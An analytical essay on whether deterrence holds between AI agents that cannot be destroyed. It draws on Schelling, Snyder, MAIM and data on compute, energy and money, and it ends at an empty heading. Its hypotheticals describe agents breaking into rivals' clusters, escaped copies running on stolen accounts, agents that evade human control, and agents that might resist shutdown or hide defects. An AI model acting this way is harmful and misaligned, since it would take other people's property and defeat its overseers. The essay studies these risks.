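# Whether deterrence between AI systems collapses when neither side can be destroyed

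## What deterrence needs and what changes when neither side can be destroyed

Deterrence means keeping another party from acting by making it expect to be worse off if it acts. In the best-known case, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each expected that an all-out attack on the other would end in the destruction of its own society. AI agents, which are software systems that plan and act toward a goal with little human direction, may one day be much harder to destroy than a society. Software is easy to copy, and an agent with copies on scattered computers could lose most of them and start again from the rest. If two such agents came into conflict, neither could threaten to destroy the other. The usual explanation of deterrence would no longer apply, which leaves open whether either agent would still have a reason to hold back.

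Suppose agents A and B act for two rival companies. Each runs as several hundred copies in data centers across a dozen countries, on machines rented from different owners. A new computing cluster with its own power plant can serve only one of them, and B's company leases it. A could break into the cluster's control systems and run its own work there, while attacking B's copies elsewhere so that B has little capacity left to respond. But some copies would survive in places A had not found, and B would be running again within days. B could do this to A, with the same result. What could B threaten in advance that would make A leave the cluster alone?

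### Deterrence by punishment and by denial

Destruction is not part of the standard definitions of deterrence. Defense Priorities (2025), an American think tank, describes deterrence as holding coercive means in reserve to influence how an adversary weighs costs and benefits, so that it decides against an unwanted action. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling used the dictionary's wording, "to prevent from action by fear of consequences". He distinguished this from what he called compellence, a threat meant to make an opponent do something, such as give back what it has taken. B deters A if A never touches the cluster. Once A has seized it, B has to compel A to leave, which is usually harder because B must start some harmful action and keep it up until A gives way.

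The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways to deter. Deterrence by punishment threatens to impose a loss after the act. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, or at least unlikely to succeed "at an acceptable cost", as the lecture notes of Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) put it. For example, B could deter A from intruding on its cluster by threatening to wipe A's data in return, or by securing the cluster so well that A would probably fail to get in. Snyder thought denial could be the more believable threat where the defender has strong forces for it, because resisting an attack is still rational after deterrence has failed, while reprisal may not be (1961, quoted in *State of Deterrence by Denial*). He also granted that the line between the two is not perfectly sharp, as Yamashita reports in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during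 the Cold War*.

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, from the same book, Schelling also distinguished the power to seize from the power to hurt, a distinction that applies directly to opponents who cannot destroy each other. A side that is strong enough can seize what it wants regardless of its opponent's wishes. Hurting gains nothing directly and works only by giving the victim a reason to behave differently, which is why Schelling called the power to hurt "bargaining power". Opposing strengths can cancel each other out, but harm to one side does not reduce harm to the other, so two sides can hurt each other even when neither can overpower the other. Schelling's example was Cyprus, where for many years Greeks and Turks could hurt each other indefinitely while neither could take what it wanted by force.

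The power to hurt requires a victim with something to lose. Schelling remarked that a driver who threatens a collision to claim the right of way will get nowhere against an unmanned vehicle. An AI agent is like that vehicle only if nobody can obstruct its aims. Whether or not it can feel pain, an agent has something to lose if it pursues a goal and damage to its resources would set that goal back.

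### The deterrence inequality

A threat deters an attack when

sG − c < rL

where s is the chance that the attack succeeds, G the gain from success, c the cost of attacking, r the chance that punishment follows, and L the loss that the punishment imposes. The left side is what the attacker expects to gain on average, and the right side is what it expects to lose through punishment. All five are the attacker's own estimates, and an attacker who gets them wrong may attack when it should not.

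In an invented example, the cluster is worth 100 to A, and an attack costs 10 and has a 60 percent chance of success. The left side is then 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, so B's threat has to carry an expected loss of more than 50. Punishment raises the right side, while denial lowers the left. If B's security cuts the chance of success to 5 percent, the left side falls to −5, and A has no reason to attack even if B never strikes back.

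Yamashita gives an older formula by the political scientist Alexander George, in which deterrence is likely to succeed when p(C + R) > (1 − p)B. Here p is the probability of retaliation, C the attacker's cost, R the damage it risks and B the benefit of attacking. In George's version the attacker either gets the benefit or suffers retaliation, never both. Against an opponent that survives, an attacker can succeed and still be punished, which is why s and r are separate variables.

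L counts only losses that the attacker would avoid by not attacking. Schelling stressed that every threat needs a matching assurance ("if you stop I won't"), because an opponent who expects to be hit either way gains nothing by restraint and may rush to strike first. If A believes that B will eventually wipe A's data whatever A does, B's threat to wipe it has no deterrent value.

In the nuclear standoff, L was nearly everything the opponent had. Schelling described the American threat as the virtual destruction of Soviet society, with a hundred million deaths. The threat depended on what strategists call a second strike. Goldstein and Salib (2025) explain in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that each superpower kept enough weapons to retaliate effectively even after a nuclear attack, some of them on submarines scattered across the ocean. Because these weapons were hard to destroy, each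 side's cities remained vulnerable to retaliation. When L is that large, even a small r is enough. If B could inflict a loss of 1,000, any chance of punishment above 5 percent would deter A.

Even a very large threat can fail to deter. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to risk a Russian counterstrike, so the threat was not credible. In the inequality, L was immense but r was close to zero.

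Mutual invulnerability means that neither side can destroy the other, though each can still hurt the other. It caps L at the most damage the opponent can do. If the most B can do to A is worth 80, B deters A only if A believes punishment is at least 62.5 percent likely. If the cap is 40, even certain punishment does not deter A, and B must also use denial, e.g. by reducing A's chance of success to below one half.

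The other terms change too, partly in ways that strengthen deterrence. According to Yamashita, the probability of nuclear retaliation tends to be low because the retaliator is reluctant to use such destructive weapons and fears an equally destructive reply. An agent that cannot be destroyed will survive to retaliate and may do so more readily because it risks no fatal reply, so r could rise. G may also shrink, since A cannot permanently remove B as a rival and can hold the cluster only until B comes back for it. A cap on L therefore weakens deterrence without necessarily ending it. The outcome depends on the sizes of these terms, which nobody has measured for AI agents.

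### What "cannot be destroyed" assumes

Copying an AI system is the easy part of making it hard to destroy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) calls ease of duplication a fundamental fact about software-based AI systems, and notes that developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. But a thousand copies in one building share one power supply, so the copies also have to run on dispersed computers, ideally under different owners and legal systems. Identical copies also share weaknesses. The paper lists correlated failures from homogeneity among the risks of agent networks, and a flaw that lets an attacker disable one copy may expose all of them.

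To survive, an AI system also needs a way to restart. A stored copy does nothing until something notices the loss, finds a machine with power, pays for it or gets access another way, and starts the copy. The restarted copy must also have the same aims and enough of the same memory, or the opponent has effectively eliminated its rival.

An agent with spare copies can still be hurt. If A runs on twenty sites and loses ten, it survives at half capacity. It can also lose money, data it had not backed up, months of work, or the trust of the company it acts for, and spare copies bring none of these back. Schelling gave an example of pressure that worked without any destruction. In June 1945 French troops under de Gaulle had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that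 the French army would get no more supplies until it withdrew. The army depended entirely on those supplies, and the threat worked, though France was an ally with many other reasons to comply.

That neither side can be destroyed is an assumption about future AI systems. Agents in use in 2026 still depend heavily on hardware that people own and can switch off.

### Chronic, limited or pointless

If two agents reached that condition, their conflict might become chronic. A raids the cluster, B recovers and raids in turn, and this goes on for years because neither can finish it. Both would steadily use up resources on attack and repair, and the cluster might change hands several times or stand half idle. According to Schelling, in the great wars up to 1945 one side had to defeat the other's army before it could inflict decisive pain on the nation behind it. That defeat opened the way to surrender.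 An opponent that always recovers may never suffer such a defeat, so the conflict may never reach a point where one side surrenders.

The conflict might instead stay limited. A would steal computing time and probe the cluster's defenses but leave B's main data stores and its company's other business alone, and B would answer on the same scale. Nuclear strategists call a similar pattern the stability-instability paradox. Because neither side dares to start an all-out war, each is relatively free to provoke and fight at lower levels. The parallel is only partial, because agents that survive anything don't face the catastrophe that deters nuclear powers from all-out war. Their restraint would have to come from what each would lose by escalating or from some shared understanding about targets, and such understandings weaken over time. Schelling described one way this can happen, "salami tactics",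 in which an intruder advances by steps too small to provoke the response that a single large step would have drawn.

Or fighting might be pointless: A would lose more than it gained by attacking, even before any punishment, because B would take back whatever A took. Attacks would then be rare, and the two agents might share the cluster's time or settle the matter with a payment. Winston Churchill made a related argument in a 1934 speech that Schelling quotes. He thought two powers probably would not use a method of war if they could do each other equal damage with it and neither gained an advantage, though he admitted that he could not prove this in theory. Within six years German and British aircraft were bombing each other's cities. Schelling also observed that the governments fighting the First World War had chances to end it from the Battle of the Marne in 1914 onward, but they fought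 on. So pointless conflict can still happen, and it can also be chronic, or both limited and chronic.

### Patience and broken promises

How much a capped loss matters to A depends on how long B can keep imposing it. Economists weight future losses with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values the next round relative to this one. At 0.9, a loss of 10 in the next round counts as 9 now, and the same loss a round later counts as 8.1. Suppose B can inflict a loss of 10 on A in every round after the attack, forever. With a discount factor of 0.8, A values the total loss at 40, which falls short of the 50 needed above. At 0.9 the total is 90, and at 0.99 it is 990, nearly as much as the nuclear-sized loss of 1,000. A patient agent can therefore face a very large L made up entirely of small injuries, provided that elimination does not cut the series short.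 This assumes that B keeps up the campaign, which also imposes losses on B. Schelling noted that whoever applies pressure until the other side yields must be able to bear it for just as long.

Even if both agents are patient, they may be unable to trust a settlement. The lecture text *Rationalist Theories of War* assumes that communities generally want peace, though not on any terms, and offers explanations for why they still fail to settle. One is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Suppose A and B agree to split the cluster. A uses its half to build better tools for breaking in, and a year later it can take the rest at little risk. B can foresee this at the start and may prefer to fight while the odds are even. Schelling saw the same difficulty in threats meant to push an opponent back a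 mile, since the side making the threat can't easily show in advance that it won't demand a second mile. Hammond and colleagues list difficulty in making credible commitments among the main risk factors for groups of AI agents.

### The kinds of evidence

Nobody has observed two indestructible AI agents in conflict, so all the available evidence is indirect in some respect. Conceptual argument can show which threats make sense against an agent that survives, but not how large L would be. Economic data on what AI systems depend on, such as chips, electricity and money, can help estimate L. Formal models can include survival as an exact assumption and show what follows for patience, bargaining and growth, but the players in them can take only the actions the model allows.

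Experiments put people or language models into games of threat and retaliation, usually for small stakes and a short time. Historical conflicts between states that could not eliminate each other lasted much longer, but states have territory and populations that an agent would lack. Computer intrusions and criminal networks that rebuild after police action are closer to how a dispersed agent might recover. In some cases, governments have pressured an opponent's hosts and sponsors because they could not reach the opponent itself. Deployed AI agents are the right kind of actor to study, but their operators can usually still shut them down.

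## Denial and punishment as threats against an agent that survives

### The Los Alamos argument

Some analysts doubt that deterrence would work at all against an AI agent that nobody can reliably destroy. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) make this argument in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They think deterrence between states can survive some of the changes AI will bring, for example if the United States keeps many different means of retaliation ready, but they make an exception for a powerful AI system outside human control. Deterrence requires an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh costs and change its behavior to avoid punishment, and they doubt such a system would share "those incentives or decision-loops". Once it can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing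 power or energy, economic sanctions, legal liability and even physical force may lose their effect. They conclude that it "cannot be coerced by the promise of retaliation".

The argument is about a state facing one such system. Applied to two agents, it would mean that neither could deter the other. This follows only if an agent either has nothing to lose except its existence or cannot weigh its losses, and its ability to survive attacks does not establish either condition.

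### Whether the agent has anything else to lose

If an agent cared only about survival and were certain to survive, it would have nothing to lose, so B could not threaten it. But it would also have no motive to seize the cluster, since more computing power would not make it any safer. In the deterrence inequality, both G and L would be zero. An agent that needs deterring therefore wants something besides survival, and an opponent may be able to keep it from getting that.

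In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a more general argument, which they call the resource constraint thesis. Whatever its goal, an agent needs resources such as money, energy and especially compute, without which an AI system cannot run. Generous and colleagues suppose that the agent has secured its own supply, but a supply that A controls may still be within B's reach. If A owned a power plant, B or a government might be able to shut it down, because the plant would be at a fixed address. Copying does not remove A's dependence on resources, because every running copy needs a machine. A's need for hardware therefore grows with the number of copies, even though each machine matters less.

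Some sanctions leave the agent itself intact. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an arrangement in which an offending agent would lose its registration and with it the legal protection of the system in which agents trade. Other agents would have to refuse it service or risk sanctions themselves, and the rules could let them seize its assets without liability. The precedent is medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew legal protection from an offender and left the punishment to private parties. The agent might not escape the sanction by copying itself, because a new agent from a sanctioned lineage could have trouble joining the system. But the sanction is only effective to the extent that the agent depends on the system, so an agent that could get what it needed by theft or in an informal economy would lose much less.

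Punishment is weakest against an agent with large ambitions and few possessions, such as a newly escaped copy running on a stolen account, because there is very little anyone can take from it. If it later acquires data centers, money and trading partners, it will have more to lose.

### Whether the agent can weigh losses

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) points out that AI agents do not by default explicitly value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment would deter them. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), sanctions change human conduct through a person's body, assets and feelings. An AI agent has none of these in the usual sense, so punishing it afterwards has no demonstrated effect on what it does next. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) adds that most deployed systems have no durable preferences about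 their own future. A language model often retains nothing between calls unless developers build that continuity around it.

These objections fit present systems better than the agent that Generous and colleagues have in mind. That agent preserves itself and acquires compute and energy, which requires planning and therefore comparing the downsides of different actions. It need not value money for its own sake. Arbel and colleagues argue that if a sanction on balance sets back an agent's goal, a competent agent will avoid the act that triggers it, whether or not the agent is conscious.

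An agent that weighs losses can still be hard to deter. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* lists knowledge of what the adversary values among Schelling's requirements for deterrence, and outsiders may struggle to tell what an AI agent values. The agent might also adopt a fixed policy of ignoring threats, so that others gain nothing by making them.

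Punishment is also harder to target when an agent has copies. Arbel and colleagues warn that a sanction on the wrong AI will not deter the one that did the harm. If all of A's copies work toward the same goal and draw on the same funds, B can set A back by damaging any of them. If their goals have diverged, the copy planning the next raid may not care what happens to the others. Arbel and colleagues propose a type of corporation that AI agents would run and that would own the resources they need. A court could then take the corporation's property, and agents would have a reason to share control only with others that had the same goals.

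Building agents that care more about punishment also creates a risk. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* warns that an agent with a strong interest in preserving itself might resist shutdown or hide its defects.

If an agent could not weigh losses, threats of denial would not deter it either. Schaub (2009) explains that an adversary compares the expected value of complying with that of defying. Threats of denial and punishment both work only on an adversary that makes this comparison. Good security could still keep such an agent out of the cluster, but that would be defense rather than deterrence, a distinction central to Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961).

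### What survival denies an attacker

Elimination means removing an opponent from the contest for good. B can recover from any attack, which completely denies A that one aim. If A attacks only to eliminate B, the attack fails and s is zero. For other aims, B's survival does not change s. A can still occupy the cluster, empty B's accounts or drive B out of a country where its company does business, even if B has spare copies elsewhere.

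Most human wars have not aimed to eliminate the enemy. According to Military Strategy Magazine, coercion and deterrence occur in virtually every type of war except genocidal war, which aims to eradicate a population. On this view, even ethnic cleansing is essentially an attempt to drive people from a territory. If neither side could be destroyed, elimination would therefore be impossible, but the more common aims of war would remain.

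An attacker may also want to destroy its rival so that it can keep what it takes. Mutual invulnerability rules this out but still allows temporary elimination, which puts an opponent out of action for a time. If A shuts B down for a week and runs its own work on B's cluster, B gets the cluster back but not the week's computing time. B's recovery therefore reduces G only a little when the prize is something A can use up or copy quickly, such as computing time or a secret. It reduces G much more when the prize is territory or a building, which A would have to keep defending each time B returned.

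### Limited and total punishment

A nuclear threat is hard to believe because carrying it out could be suicidal. B's threat to wipe some of A's data is easier to believe because B would survive whatever A did in return and could punish A again after the next raid.

In the invented example, B had to threaten an expected loss of more than 50. If a total threat would mean a loss of 1,000 for A, but A thinks there is only a 3 percent chance that B would carry it out, the expected loss is 30 and A attacks. A limited threat of a 60-point loss that A considers 90 percent likely gives an expected loss of 54, which is just enough to deter A. But if the cluster were worth 200 to A instead of 100, A's expected gain would rise to 110, and a punishment of 60 would fail even if it were certain. The total threat would then deter A if A put its likelihood above 11 percent. Limited punishment is therefore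 the better deterrent for modest prizes, but it may be useless for very large ones unless B can repeat it often enough for the losses to add up.

One raid and one reprisal also give A a better idea of whether B will respond to the next raid and how much harm the response will do. A nuclear power can't safely demonstrate its willingness to retaliate this way. But B's reprisal can also weaken its position, because if A recovers more easily than it expected, it will take the next threat less seriously.

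Even limited punishment can be frightening to carry out between nuclear powers. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defense, observes that Western states can no longer punish Moscow through its Warsaw Pact allies, so punishment would now require strikes on Russian soil. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) describes how an aggressor who seizes territory in small, stealthy steps worries less about retaliation, while the defender worries about escalation and keeps responding too weakly.

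Two agents that cannot destroy each other would have less to fear from escalation, but each would still lose something by punishing the other. Suppose a reprisal takes B 20 units of effort and provokes a counterattack that does damage equal to another 30. B gains from punishing A only if that prevents later raids that would lose it more than 50. Since A will always survive to raid again, B has a lasting reason to build a reputation for responding. But A is also bolder, because it can attack without risking a fatal reply.

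B also has to know who attacked it. Generous and colleagues note that an aggressor is deterred only if it thinks it might get caught, and that AI could make sophisticated cyberattacks very hard to trace. If B can identify its attacker only half the time, r cannot exceed 50 percent, and the expected loss from a punishment of 60 is at most 30.

### The dispute over Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Denial and punishment are harder to separate in practice than in the inequality. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence between major powers called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, because the rival might then dominate everyone else. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project. The possible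 measures form an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers to wider hostilities against assets unrelated to AI.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) draws the line between denial and punishment partway up this ladder. Sabotage is denial because it makes a state expect its project to fail, while wider hostilities are punishment because they would leave the state worse off even if the project succeeded.

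MIRI doubts that denial would be strong enough to deter. Developers can restore the last good version after an attack on a training run. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit, and AI hardware spread across several operators would be difficult to attack thoroughly. Sabotage would therefore cause delay, which may not deter a state that believes world dominance is at stake. MIRI concludes that deterrence would probably have to rely on the threat of wider hostilities, which would turn MAIM into deterrence by punishment, with a greater risk of uncontrolled escalation.

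*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes a related objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, that a state that halts its own project gives up about as much as sabotage would take from it, so it loses little by trying. In the inequality, this puts L close to zero, so only a very low s can deter. If success is worth 10,000 and an attempt costs 100, sabotage has to keep the chance of success below 1 percent.

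Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state that pressed on would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They hope to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it needs neither, because states would sabotage a threatening project in advance, and the risk of sabotage discourages the builder regardless of who would carry it out.

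The reply is convincing on attribution, since sabotage lowers s even if nobody can trace it. On the strength of the threat, it mostly offers delay, but the critics had asked for prevention. The upper rungs of the ladder still depend on a state's willingness to use them, so they have the same credibility problem as nuclear threats.

MAIM concerns states rather than AI agents, and it assumes that both sides are vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that frontier AI development takes place in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise says that the stability of such a regime depends on each side's ability to see and sabotage the other's projects, and it describes how stable the regime would be as uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect projects to become less exposed as algorithms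 improve and developers learn to train AI across many sites. If projects also became very resistant to sabotage, the only remaining threat would be missile attacks, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. An agent already dispersed over hundreds of machines might not be a worthwhile target even for missiles.

MIRI also reports that in tabletop exercises about a race to superintelligence, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued at a slower pace. Two surviving agents might end up in a similar limited but chronic conflict, where each can slow the other but not deter it. MIRI calls this a limited sample, and the games were about governments rather than AI systems.

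Two agents could be equally hard to destroy, but losing a site might set one back by less than an hour and the other by a year. We cannot determine from conceptual argument which of them a real agent would resemble, or how strongly it would respond to the prospect of such a loss.

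## Compute, energy and money as things to threaten

In the deterrence inequality, L depends on who can take away an agent's computers, electricity and money, and on how soon the agent can replace them. Published figures on chips, power and prices help estimate L, but they describe companies. No AI agent now owns such assets at scale, so any estimate of an agent's losses is an inference from companies' losses.

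### Compute

An agent uses chips to run its copies, and many more to train an improved successor. Generous and colleagues think strategic advantage may soon depend more on securing abundant computing power than on scarce human experts.

The research organization Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Some of the heaviest users own very little. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their compute from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

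A large agent would probably rent machines from the same few firms. Any of these firms could stop some of the agent's copies by closing an account, without attacking anything. Two rival agents, A and B, might also run in the same buildings, and then B could not cut the power to A's machines without risking its own.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of power for computing hardware. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 follows with 946 MW and OpenAI's site at Abilene with 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The data center figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch AI expects about four in five to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

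One site can hold a large part of a company's capacity. Epoch AI measures compute in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. It puts the New Carlisle site at about 470,000 H100 equivalents in late December 2025 and lists Anthropic as the user. For the same month, it estimates Anthropic's total use at 1.19 million, with a 90 percent interval from 842,000 to 1.717 million. On the middle estimate, losing New Carlisle would have removed about 40 percent of Anthropic's compute, with a range of 27 to 56 percent across the interval.

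How long replacement takes depends on whether the agent can rent computing capacity or has to build it. An agent with good backups might be running on other rented machines within hours or days, if it can find any. New chips take weeks or months to install after delivery, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and the largest sites take just under two years to go from empty land to operation, according to its *AI data centers* (2026). A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, can also slow delivery. The International Energy Agency expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

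Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that the leading developers currently leave a lot of the world's AI compute to others, whom an agent could try to outbid. But Epoch AI also thinks the leading developers may take a much larger share within a few years, which would leave less for an agent to rent.

Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers in March 2026 caused a sudden loss of compute. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that drones directly hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged infrastructure there. At the end of April, Amazon still expected restoration in the Emirates to take several months, and its status page listed 37 services there as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several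 months* (2026).

Cloud companies protect customers against a fire or a power cut by running several data centers in each region, so that one can take over from another. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three in the Emirates at once, which defeated recovery plans that relied on a single region. Amazon urged its customers to move their work elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. The buildings were out of use for months, but a customer with copies on another continent lost only the time it took to switch, and a dispersed agent would be in the same position.

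Bystanders shared the loss. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported outages in banking and payments.

Iran used explosives, but a rival agent working only through software might be able to switch machines off or wipe them. Undamaged machines can be running again much sooner. A loss would therefore last months only if the machines were physically damaged or the victim couldn't find replacements on the market.

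### Energy

An agent needs electricity to run and cool its chips. According to the IEA, agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text generation. A utility, grid operator, fuel supplier or government can cut the supply, and so can an intruder who gets into the control systems or damages a substation.

If an intruder only trips a switch, power may return within hours, but replacing destroyed equipment can take years. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the agency's 2026 findings, gives lead times of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. The IEA estimated in 2025 that a new transmission line can take four to eight years in advanced economies. Projects with a combined capacity of more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's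 *IEA 2026 electricity report*, though that total includes solar and wind farms as well as data centers.

These figures are waiting times for new orders in a crowded market. An operator would recover faster if it had a spare transformer in storage or if a government moved it to the front of the queue. When assessing a threat, the figures are best read as the delay an unprepared victim could face.

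Some data center owners are building their own gas plants because grid connections are slow. This frees them from the grid operator, but it is expensive. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) calculates that reliable supply from onsite gas requires 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data center's demand. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that demand from AI data centers swings widely and fast, which gas plants cannot easily match.

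The cluster that A and B both want has its own power plant. B could threaten to wreck the plant's turbines if A seizes the cluster, leaving A with chips it might be unable to run for years. But B's company leases the cluster, and B would rather get it back in working order, so A may doubt that B would carry out the threat. A threat against a site that only A uses would be easier to believe.

A power cut is also hard to confine to one victim. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, the slides that accompany the agency's report, counted 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States, 19 of them within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people. If a data center shares a substation with such a city, an attack on the substation could black out homes and hospitals. Harm to bystanders does not increase L unless A or its principal cares about them, but it gives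 a government a reason to act against B. That makes the punishment riskier for B and therefore less likely.

### Money

An agent can spend money on almost anything it lacks, including machines, electricity, data and human labor. Whether an opponent can take the money away depends on who keeps the record of it.

A bank balance is an entry in the bank's books. When a court orders a freeze, or a government puts the account holder on a sanctions list, the bank stops making payments from the account. The money is still there, but the holder can't use it. In practice the holder would be a company or person acting for the agent, because the law does not generally treat AI systems as persons who can own property.

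A cloud account holds less money, but losing it can do more damage. If the provider suspends it, the machines stop and the customer loses access to stored files and any prepaid credit. An agent that has copies in thirty countries but pays for all of them through one account therefore has a single point of failure.

Stablecoins are digital tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for ordinary currency, usually at one dollar each. An agent can hold them without a bank, but two large issuers, Tether and Circle, can still stop it from transferring their tokens. The programs that record who owns the tokens reject any transfer from an address that the issuer has put on a blocked list.

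Bitcoin has no issuer, so no company can freeze coins at their address. Anyone who knows the matching private key, a long secret number, can spend them. The owner still needs someone who will accept them, and an exchange that follows sanctions law may refuse to convert them into dollars. A rival that copies the key can also take everything in minutes, and no bank can reverse the payment, so assets that nobody can freeze may be the easiest to steal for an opponent whose main skill is breaking into computers.

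B can't freeze A's money itself, so it has to persuade a bank, court or issuer to do it, either with evidence that A broke the law or with a deception that may later be discovered. Pressure on the owners of machines works in a similar way. A freeze can last days or years. An agent with enough money elsewhere to cover its bills can wait out a short freeze, but it would have to earn back stolen money. Unlike a blackout, a freeze does little harm to outsiders other than unpaid suppliers and employees.

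### What an outage would be worth

Suppose A earns 1 million dollars a day, and B can take away 40 percent of A's capacity for 90 days. If earnings fall in proportion to capacity, A loses

0.4 × 1 million × 90 = 36 million dollars

plus rebuilding costs. If A thinks punishment is 50 percent likely, its expected loss is 18 million plus half the rebuilding costs. B's threat then deters only attacks whose expected net gain, sG − c in the inequality, is below that sum.

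Rebuilding can be by far the larger part. The IEA puts the capital cost of a cutting-edge AI data center, including its computing equipment, at 40,000 to 50,000 dollars per kilowatt. If A owned the lost capacity and it drew 10 MW, about one percent of New Carlisle's power, rebuilding it completely would cost 400 to 500 million dollars. B's threat would then deter A from attacks with an expected net gain of up to 218 million dollars at the lower rebuilding cost, or 268 million at the higher one.

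If A rented those 10 MW, the owner would pay for the reconstruction, and A's expected loss would fall back to 18 million dollars. It would be lower still if A had been paying 250,000 dollars a day in rent and stopped when the machines failed. A would then lose only 150,000 a day, or 13.5 million over 90 days, and at even odds of punishment the threat would deter only attacks worth less than 6.75 million to A. If A had stolen the compute, it would have no rent to save, but it may be able to replace the compute by breaking into another company's machines. If that took five days, A would lose 2 million, and the threat would deter only attacks worth less than 1 million. The owner of the stolen machines might lose far more than either agent.

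Renting therefore greatly weakens the threat, and the developers with the most advanced AI systems mostly rent. B could instead threaten something A owns, such as its data or cash, or try to turn A's landlord against it.

Redundancy also weakens the threat. If A keeps enough spare capacity elsewhere to make up half of what it lost, its lost income falls from 36 million to 18 million. If it can rent full replacements after nine days, it loses 3.6 million. But A pays for spare capacity every day, whether or not an attack comes, and that capacity helps only if the same attack can't reach it, as Amazon's customers in the Emirates found.

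Scarcity strengthens the threat. If A could find no replacement for two years, it would lose 292 million dollars in income, and at even odds the threat would be worth 146 million before any rebuilding. But scarcity also makes B's cluster more valuable to A, which raises G along with L, so a memory shortage could make a raid more tempting and reprisal more painful. Which effect is larger depends on how much A would gain from the cluster and how much capacity A already has at risk.

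The sum may overstate the lost earnings. An agent that loses 40 percent of its capacity would presumably drop its least profitable work first and lose less than 40 percent of its earnings, unless its main task needs all the machines at once. The sum also leaves out any lasting loss in A's position relative to B if B keeps growing while A repairs the damage.

The 90 days and the 50 percent are invented figures. The industry data don't include what matters most in a particular case. Epoch AI's figures cover who owns chips and who uses them, but not how many are idle on a given day or who would rent them to an agent under attack.

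### Whether the agent minds the loss

A financial penalty can deter an agent only if the agent cares about money, which Kolt doubts in *Governing AI Agents*. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". Developers could program an agent to care about its own funds, but Kolt warns that this would give it a conflict of interest with the people it works for. He adds that the problem with AI agents is often competence rather than motivation. If A intruded on the cluster because it had misread its instructions, the threat of a fine would not have stopped it.

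The usual reply to the objection that an AI agent may not care about money is the resource constraint thesis of Arbel and colleagues, which holds that the agent still needs money for nearly any aim. Kolt himself notes limited but growing evidence that AI systems pursue something like self-interest, and cites work on power-seeking by Turner and others. The agent's principal often wants the money too, and a company that loses 36 million dollars has a reason to restrain its agent even if the agent doesn't care about the loss.

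The reply refutes the claim that such an agent has nothing to lose, but it does not justify using the dollar figure as L. If A values money only as a means, a loss matters only as much as it sets back A's aim, and that setback can matter much less or much more to A than the market price suggests. An agent with 100 million dollars that it has no plans to spend would hardly notice a freeze on 30 million. An agent that has to finish a design by Friday could fail completely because of a three-day outage that costs it 1.2 million in earnings. B would have to know A's goal and deadline, as well as what A owns, to choose a punishment that deters A.

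## Models of repeated conflict with and without elimination

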